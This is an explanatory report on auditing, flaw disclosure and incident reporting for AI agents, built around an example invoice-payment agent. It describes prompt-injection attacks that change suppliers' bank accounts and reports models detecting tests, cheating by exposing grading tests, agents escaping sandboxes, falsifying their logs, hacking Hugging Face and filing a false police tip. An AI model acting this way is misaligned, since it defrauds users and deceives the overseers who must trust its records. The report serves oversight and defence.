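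Neither company's arrangement includes testing the wholesaler's agent. OpenAI's first assessments concern models in training and internal use, so the accounting-software firm could learn more from them about the model it rents. The firm would still need someone to test that model with the mailbox and payment tool attached.

### Who controls what auditors publish

Companies that give auditors access usually have some control over what the auditors publish. METR has worked under several sets of terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote private reports for the participating companies, which then approved the non-public information it could disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed older terms, even though METR published it after Anthropic's October announcement.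 The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

| Work | Could the company block publication? | Could it remove or delay parts? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | Yes, through the same approval |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October 2026 | Yes | Anthropic could remove any part, but removed nothing |
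| METR's study inside Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo's work inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | No general veto | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays |

OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes the power to delay. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

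Under a stricter rule for interviews, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team skipped the last round of tests, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record showing that the tests weren't run. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep some of the most useful evidence from the public.

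*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. But a company without a veto can still remove important evidence from a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to disclose the removal and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

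The redactions led to a dispute with the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would let the committee check whether the missing evidence supports the findings without revealing it to competitors, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

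Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. Auditors who publish only a verdict are also hard to assess, so a company could choose a friendly one without anybody noticing. If auditors publish their methods and evidence, other scientists can disagree with them.

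The case for full publication is weaker while an agent's flaw is unrepaired. If an auditor published the six invoices that fooled the wholesaler's agent, fraudsters could copy them immediately. The auditor could instead give the firm the full text and publish only the types of attack, their success rates and the resulting harm. Once the firm had repaired the agent, the auditor would have much less reason to withhold the invoices.

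### Certificates and tests of the agent

Many vendors answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Outside auditors produce both, but they mainly examine how the company runs itself.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls a service company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company has to show that it assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and keeps improving its procedures.

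Like the ISO 27001 certificates that enterprise vendors publish, neither document shows how the agent handles a fraudulent invoice.

Testing the agent, by contrast, can miss weaknesses in the firm's security controls. A tester who sends it a thousand invoices won't discover that a former employee's password still opens the customer database, but a SOC 2 auditor might. The wholesaler should ask for both kinds of evidence and read the scope of each, because a certificate may cover the firm's older bookkeeping product and leave out the agent it launched in March.

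### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the developer's money or goodwill has a reason to be lenient. METR relies on donations, refuses funding from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, partly for its own research and engineering.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Financial auditors would generally have to step aside over close personal ties of this kind.

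The point about withdrawal is hard to answer because METR is there by invitation, but its published reviews don't look especially friendly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has a more direct financial relationship with Accenture, the consulting company it chose in September as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist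 yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's current arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

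A small vendor will nearly always have to pay for its own audit. The contract can reduce the resulting conflict of interest by fixing the fee and the pass marks before testing starts and by letting the auditor disclose a failure. Customers should also ask how many audits the vendor commissioned in the past year, because it could hire three auditors and show only the most favorable report.

### Audits of an agent that has since changed

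METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after the date the review covers. That is quick for careful work, but a popular harness updated twice a day would have had more than 200 releases in that time.

Auditors can give the vendor automated tests to run on every release. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Automated tests won't catch every new flaw, and a vendor could tune its agent to pass them, so the auditor should return with new tests after a major change.

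The audited agent may also be set up differently from the customer's. If the wholesaler has raised the payment limit and connected its payroll folder, the audit is still useful for judging how often hidden instructions fool the agent, but it understates how much money the agent could lose and doesn't cover the payroll data.

A small test can fill part of this gap. The wholesaler could email itself ten invoices with hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank account to one the wholesaler owns. If the agent follows the instructions in any of them and a payment goes through, the money stays in the company.

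### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but auditors have little to compare that behaviour with when the model suspects most tests. If a model showed suspicion in 96% of 300 tests, only 12 would remain for comparison, far too few to measure a rare kind of misbehaviour. Even in some of those 12, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

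In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That was always a strong claim, and it is much harder to defend for models that often consider whether they are being tested.

Auditors can make tests more realistic by copying a company's real work and adding one dangerous detail. For the invoice agent, they could take last month's mailbox, replace the private information and hide an instruction in one PDF. With access to logs, they can compare the agent's behaviour in tests and in real use. With access to the weights, they can try to weaken the internal pattern that accompanies the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and see whether it then behaves worse. Researchers can't be sure they have found the whole pattern, so it is only moderately reassuring if the model behaves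 no worse.

Models can also undermine a test by cheating. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts, so a single score would have been misleading. METR also thinks the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to test the agent in the form customers use.

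### What an audit summary should contain

The wholesaler doesn't need the auditor's full report. It needs a few pages that let it decide which permissions to give the agent, and those pages should cover:

- The exact versions of the model, harness, prompts and tools, and the dates of the tests.
- The permissions, payment limit and safeguards in force during the tests.
- What the auditor could see, and what the firm refused to show.
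- How many attacks of each type the auditor tried, how many succeeded, and what the agent did each time.
- Which flaws the firm has repaired, and whether the auditor tested the repairs.
- Who paid, what other business the auditor does with the firm, and what anyone removed from the report.
- Which changes to the agent would make the results out of date.

The number of attempts matters even if every attack failed. Suppose the auditor tries n independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

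p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be about 1%. After 30, it could be about 10%, so "no successful attacks" means little without the number of attempts. The formula also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a fraudster could invent a new kind.

The wholesaler may use the list of permissions first. If the auditor tested the agent only while it was drafting payments, the wholesaler should leave the payment tool switched off until someone has tested that tool too.

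## Reporting flaws and incidents after release

People keep finding problems after an audit ends. A researcher may discover a new way to deceive the invoice agent, or the wholesaler may notice that a payment went to a stranger. Whoever finds a problem usually can't fix it, so they have to report it to someone who can.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that makes it possible to break a system's safety or security policies, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, a filter that misses some hidden instructions is a flaw, and a payment to a fraudster is an incident.

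### One flaw with three owners

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is security researchers' established routine for handling flaws in ordinary software. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the developer fixes it, and then they publish it. Publishing too early helps attackers, but without publication customers don't learn that they need the update. Researchers therefore usually set a deadline. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and companies, normally allows 45.

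Suppose a researcher splits a hidden instruction across three invoice attachments. The invoice agent's filter checks each attachment separately and finds nothing wrong, but the model reads all three together and changes a supplier's bank account. The disclosure might go like this:

1. Day 1. The researcher, who has used only their own test account and invented invoices, sends the accounting-software firm the three files, the agent's version and a record of what the agent did.
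2. Day 4. The firm repeats the attack 200 times, because the model's responses vary. The attack works 28 times, or 14%.
3. Day 10. The firm changes the harness to check attachments together and to block payments to a new account number until a person confirms it.
4. Day 12. The firm sends the files to the model provider, which finds that the model also obeys the split instruction in other harnesses. The provider plans to train its next model to resist such attacks, but that model is four months away.
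5. Day 30. The firm asks its customers to install the update. The wholesaler does so and checks every bank account that the agent has changed since March.
6. Day 90. The deadline arrives.

The accounting-software firm and the wholesaler are ready for publication on day 90, but the model provider isn't. If the researcher publishes the files, fraudsters can try them on every other agent that uses the same model. The firm can't warn those agents' developers because it doesn't know who they are. The provider of a hosted model at least has a list of its customers, but nobody has a complete list of who uses an open-weights model.

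A reasonable compromise would be to publish the type of attack and the harness fix on day 90, but withhold the files until the new model is released. Other developers could then add the same confirmation step without waiting for the provider.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as a fix. If the new model follows the split instruction 1% of the time, the provider has made the attack much less useful but hasn't removed the flaw. The confirmation step is a more complete fix because it works even when the model follows the instruction.

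### CVE records

A publicly known flaw in ordinary software usually gets a CVE record, an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Each record has a number and lists the product, the affected versions and often the version that fixes the flaw. Software can match these records against a component list.

A CVE record would suit the firm's part of the flaw. It could state that versions of the agent before 4.2 check attachments separately, so the wholesaler would know to install 4.2. The model's part is harder to record. A hosted model may change without a new version number, and the attack works only some of the time. The attack may also work on several companies' models, leaving no single product to name. Its severity depends on the agent around the model, since the same 14% success rate is a nuisance in an agent that drafts payments but a serious danger in one that sends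 them.

Some prompt injection flaws have CVE records. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email that made the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They learned from the record that their data had been at risk, but it listed no version number for them to check.

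The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue that gives each AI flaw an ID number. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. AVID concentrates on the development phase and doesn't currently cover deployment. The split instruction is dangerous mainly because of how the firm and the wholesaler deployed the model, so AVID would be a poor place to record it.

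### Bug bounties and other ways to report

A researcher first has to find out where to send a report. Some companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, while others have a disclosure programme that accepts reports but does not pay for them.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel. Another 44% had policies that didn't mention AI flaws. Only 17% explained which AI reports they accepted, and these were typically model providers.

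Even a vendor with a bounty may reject a prompt-injection report. In the same study, 71% of vendors accept reports of prompt injection and 90% accept reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. These percentages presumably cover only vendors that take a position, since most of the 264 don't. A researcher who finds a new prompt injection therefore often has to submit it to learn whether the vendor will accept it.

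Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting options existed. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. Only three of the 12 let reporters remain anonymous, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

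The forms also vary in length, from 7 fields in OpenAI's bounty form to 53 in the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. A long form helps the company reproduce the flaw, but a volunteer may give up halfway. Most forms have a field for the model's name but no standard place for its version or how the reporter accessed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, since people use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. For the invoice agent, the firm would also need the harness version and the permissions in force.

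### A shared flaw report

An earlier paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard flaw reports, wider disclosure programmes and a way to distribute reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) develops the proposal for distributing reports. A coordination centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels they need. For instance, Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports with cybersecurity consequences.

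FLARE-AI is a working form that implements these proposals. The reporter answers a few questions about the type of problem, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. It has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter can download the completed form or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

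With a form like this, the researcher could send the split-instruction report to both the accounting-software firm and the model provider on day 1, eleven days sooner for the provider. But each extra recipient adds a risk that the files could leak. A database that publishes its entries shouldn't receive the files until the repair is ready, so the form needs to state who will see what and when. The consultation helped make the form usable, but finding out whether companies repair flaws faster with it will require real reports.

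### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a hosted agent may break its terms of use. The company hosting it could close their account or sue, and some of the tests may resemble a crime. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to research on harmful behaviour that isn't a security flaw.

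Companies can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow published rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends extending this protection to people who test AI systems in good faith. Under sensible rules for the invoice agent, researchers would use their own accounts and invented invoices, and would stop if they reached anyone else's data.

This promise is harder to make for an agent because agents interact with other companies' systems. The accounting-software firm can promise not to sue a researcher, but it can't promise that on behalf of the model provider, the company that hosts the model, or a supplier whose website the agent visits during the test. The firm could give researchers a test version connected to an imitation mailbox and bank, which would also protect the suppliers. It would still need the model provider's agreement, since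 the provider might otherwise detect the attacks and close the firm's account.

Some evidence of flaws is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated. A researcher who saves an example and attaches it to a report could commit a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gives reporters guidance on such evidence.

### When an authorised agent does harm

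Companies can report incidents consistently only if they agree on what an incident is. NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents uses a definition from US law. One part of that definition covers events that endanger, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system.

Anthropic argued in its filing to CAISI that this definition misses a kind of harm that agents can cause. The agent described earlier, which worked out employees' salaries from files it had permission to read, is an example. Nobody broke in, and the agent arguably had lawful authority because its deployer had granted the access. Confidentiality wasn't breached in the technical sense either, since the agent was allowed to open all of those files.

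The filing found the same gap in other NIST documents. All seven examples of incidents in NIST's guide begin with "an attacker". A guide to attacks on machine learning leaves out failures caused by poor design, and one on misuse leaves out accidents. A draft on the risks of generative AI mentioned systems with wrongly specified goals, but NIST removed this from the final version. Anthropic thinks each of these choices was reasonable for its own document, but as a result none of the documents covers an agent that works properly and still does something harmful.

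Anthropic's argument is somewhat too strong, because Anthropic discusses only part of the definition. The other part covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. If the wholesaler had a written policy that the agent may not enter into contracts, an unrequested subscription renewal could qualify as an incident even though the payment was within the agent's permissions. The definition does have a gap when nobody has foreseen the action and written a rule against it. This will happen often with agents, because they find ways to reach a goal that their users didn't think of.

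Seven months after the filing, NIST's AI standards centre, the US National Security Agency and CISA introduced the term "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's policies or controls. These policies can be implicit, so the operator doesn't have to predict every mistake. An event that could easily have become a control incident is called a near-miss.

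The table applies both definitions to agents like the wholesaler's. Some of the answers are debatable.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent change a supplier's bank account | Yes, an attacker altered records without authority | No, because the attacker instructed the agent |
| The agent renews a subscription without a request | Only if this broke a policy | Probably, if the cost is significant |
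| The agent works out salaries from permitted files | Only if this broke a policy | Probably, since it was barred from the personnel system |
| The agent misreads a request and deletes too many emails | Doubtful, because the user authorised deletion | Doubtful, because the user did ask it to delete emails |
| A clerk stops an unrequested payment at the last moment | Only if the payment would have broken a policy | Near-miss |

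The first row may surprise a deployer because NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count the injection as a control incident. This helps investigators separate attacks from cases where an agent goes wrong on its own. But a vendor could report "no control incidents this year" even if prompt injections had caused its agents to pay a hundred fraudulent invoices with customers' money. Customers should ask for counts of both control incidents and prompt injections.

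The emails show that the new definition doesn't fully solve Anthropic's problem. The agent did roughly what the user asked, and the harm came from an ambiguous sentence. Anthropic accepts that no definition can settle such cases in advance, because they depend on what the user meant. A vendor could record them separately, perhaps as "misunderstood instructions", without first deciding whether they are incidents.

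*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a different test. Before release, the developer would explain why its system doesn't threaten national security, and any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident. The same approach could work for an agent card. If the accounting-software firm claims that hidden instructions succeed 2% of the time, and a new attack succeeds 14% of the time, the firm has an incident to report before anyone loses money. But a vendor that makes vague claims would have little to report, so the test only works if somebody checks the claims first.

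NIST is still developing its guidance on AI incidents. On 2 November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its incident guide and clarify what model developers, deployers and users each have to do. Until it finishes, a deployer can define "incident" in its own contracts.

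### Whom to tell after an incident

The October practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though some may also suit deployers. The ten practices are grouped into five stages. The last stage is reporting, which consists of coordinating with the affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

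Affected parties need information first because they may be able to limit the damage. If the invoice agent has sent money to the wrong account, the wholesaler should call its bank within minutes and then tell the supplier and the accounting-software firm. A useful message would include the times of the agent's actions, the accounts and files it touched, whether it can still reach them, and the name of someone who can answer questions.

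NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* describes incident reporting as a formal, usually one-way notice that a company sends to an authority after the event. It helps the authority see what is happening across the industry. Incident response happens in real time and requires two-way communication. A company may therefore file its report with a regulator and still fail to help the people its agent harmed.

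Public reports help companies that haven't had the incident yet. The accounting-software firm could report that its filter missed instructions split between files, and give the dates, the number of customers affected and the fix. Other developers could then check their own filters without needing the customers' names or the fraudster's exact wording.

The practices also recommend setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company. An outsider may be the first to notice that an agent has done something wrong. For example, a supplier might notice a strange cancellation days before the wholesaler does.

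### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model behind the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this.

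OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Two employees of METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no payment, and the investigators stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

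The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that, before the investigation, people believed one or two agents were responsible. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

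The investigators also found that some agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false outputs, although the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice. They saw no agent successfully alter the original source of the transcripts. The attempts at falsification are a reason to keep activity logs where the agent can't change them.

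OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, although it had said in an earlier presentation that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. It also didn't ask the investigators to assess how far the break-in went, why the safeguards failed or whether its planned repairs would work. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did in that week, but depends largely on OpenAI's report for the causes and repairs. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

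CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that some critics ask why AI companies rely on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research to investigate incidents when established firms specialise in investigating break-ins. An investigator who knows how models behave can explain why an agent joined the attack, while a security firm is better placed to establish what the agent took from Hugging Face. A serious incident probably needs both kinds of investigator, each with more than a week to work.

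METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the investigations would examine the motives behind an agent's behaviour and how training produced them. METR would prefer independent researchers to conduct the investigations or at least review them. If training rewarded cheating, fixing an exploitable flaw in one test environment would leave the agents just as likely to look for another.

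### A false tip to the police

In a much smaller incident in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was a strong response, but the information would have been useful to the police in July. If an officer had believed the tip, they could have questioned an innocent person within two months.

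The police website accepts tips from anyone, so it would be hard to argue that Claude entered it without authority. The October definition fits better, because NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised communication with outside parties as a possible control incident. Someone still has to notice the communication, and a label identifying the sender as an AI agent and giving a contact address would have let the police report it to Anthropic the same day.

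Many more incidents may have gone unnoticed than companies have disclosed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments during the summer. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch for escapes, because there was too much data for people to read.

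### What victims receive

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the October practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is largely fair, because most of the ten practices concern what the agent's operator does with its own systems, and they are voluntary, so a victim can't require a company to follow them.

The victim also starts with much less information than the developer. Hugging Face could examine its own computers, but OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning. To clean up properly, a victim needs to know what the agents copied, which passwords they found and whether they left anything behind. Anthropic's police case was worse in one respect, because the police had no reason to start looking.

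Stating what a victim should receive, and how quickly, could improve the practices. At a minimum, the operator could hand over all its records of the agents' actions against the victim's systems, let the victim's own investigator ask questions, and, once the victim has a copy of the evidence, delete any data the agents took. An operator may hesitate to do this because the victim could use the information in court, so it would help to settle the terms before an incident, at least between companies that already have a contract. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no chance to settle terms beforehand because they hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

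### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made it much easier to find flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws exploited by attackers had stayed at about 1.4%.

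With the share of exploited flaws steady at 1.4%, the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the number recorded. On these figures, attackers would have used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Reporting didn't create these flaws, and attackers might have found some of them anyway, but publishing a flaw helps them attack customers who haven't repaired it.

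Software flaws take longer to repair than to discover. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that a model can produce a report quickly, but maintainers still have to reproduce the flaw, work out whether an attacker could use it and decide who may see the details. The paper also cites research showing the need to count separately how many flaws are reported to maintainers, acknowledged, accepted and repaired.

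Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

Maintainers didn't necessarily ignore the other 96%. Some reports may have been too recent to have led to a repair, some repairs may not yet have appeared in the ledger, and some maintainers may have decided that a report was wrong. OpenClaw's maintainers closed more than half of their reports as invalid. But even if the true share were several times higher than 4%, most of the reported flaws would still be unrepaired.

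Suppose a volunteer project receives 60 valid reports a month and can fix 20 flaws. Its backlog grows by 40 a month, and a model that is better at finding flaws would make it grow faster. The project would gain more from reports that include a tested fix, or from money to pay another maintainer, than from a better model. Until the project catches up, people reporting flaws should send the most dangerous ones first and hold back the trivial ones.

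A vendor can quickly repair the harness of an agent that runs on its own servers, but the weakness in the model may remain for months, as with the split instruction. If the vendor closes the report after repairing the harness, it will record a quick repair even though the model still follows the attacker's instructions.

The number of reports is therefore a poor way to compare agents, and a vendor with no reports may be one of the 36% that have no channel for receiving them. The wholesaler would learn more by asking each vendor for its last ten serious flaws, including when it received each report, when customers got the fix, and how often the attack still worked afterwards.

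## What laws and official standards require

A vendor doesn't have to tell the wholesaler about its last ten serious flaws unless a law or contract requires it. The broadest AI law is the EU's AI Act, which covers any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based. California and New York have narrower laws for the largest model developers. Much of the official guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary, including all of NIST's.

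### How the EU's AI Act treats agents

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) and also counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. The Act's rules for both models and systems therefore apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

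Under the Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is the system's provider. The accounting-software firm is therefore the provider of the invoice agent, while the company that trained the rented model has separate duties as a model provider. The wholesaler is a deployer, but would become a provider if it built its own agent.

### What model providers have to document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the main duties for general-purpose models. Besides adopting a copyright policy, a model provider has to prepare three documents:

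| Document | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | How the provider trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation |
| Integration documentation (Annex XII) | Companies that build the model into their own systems | What the model can do, its limitations and how to connect it |
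| Training summary | The public | The content used for training, set out on the AI Office's template |

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027.

The accounting-software firm would get the second document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to include the model's intended tasks, release date, size, licence, input and output formats, and information about the training data, but not safety test results. Article 53 also requires the document to give developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, so the firm could argue that it needs to know how often prompt injections succeed. But the provider might answer with one sentence saying the model is sometimes vulnerable. The provider gives the evaluation results only to the regulator, when the regulator asks for them.

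If the document is inadequate, the firm can report the provider through a channel for companies that build on a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Article 53 doesn't require the firm to pass the document on to its customers, such as the wholesaler.

Open models are partly exempt. A provider can skip the first two documents, but not the training summary, if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use under a free licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Kimi K3 would probably be ineligible on both grounds, since its licence is restrictive and a model of that size very likely exceeds the threshold.

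Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be factors in whether it poses systemic risk, and that providers must consider its use in agents when they manage risks. The AI Office may therefore learn a good deal about how a model behaves in agents generally, but nothing about the invoice agent's payment limit.

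### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts. These agents should disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting.

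If the invoice agent emails a supplier to dispute a charge, the message should therefore identify the sender as an AI agent and name the wholesaler. Naming the wholesaler has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. The guidelines add the wholesaler's name, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

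The accounting-software firm can't predict everyone its agent will write to. Under the guidelines, providers in this position should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent could fail to follow an instruction in the system prompt, so the firm would do better to have the harness add the notice to every outgoing email.

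No notice is needed if the clerk properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it as the supplier's main contact. It is not enough that a person could step in. A company that relies on this exception should be able to show that the clerk really reviewed the drafts, which would be hard if its activity log recorded the clerk approving each email within a second.

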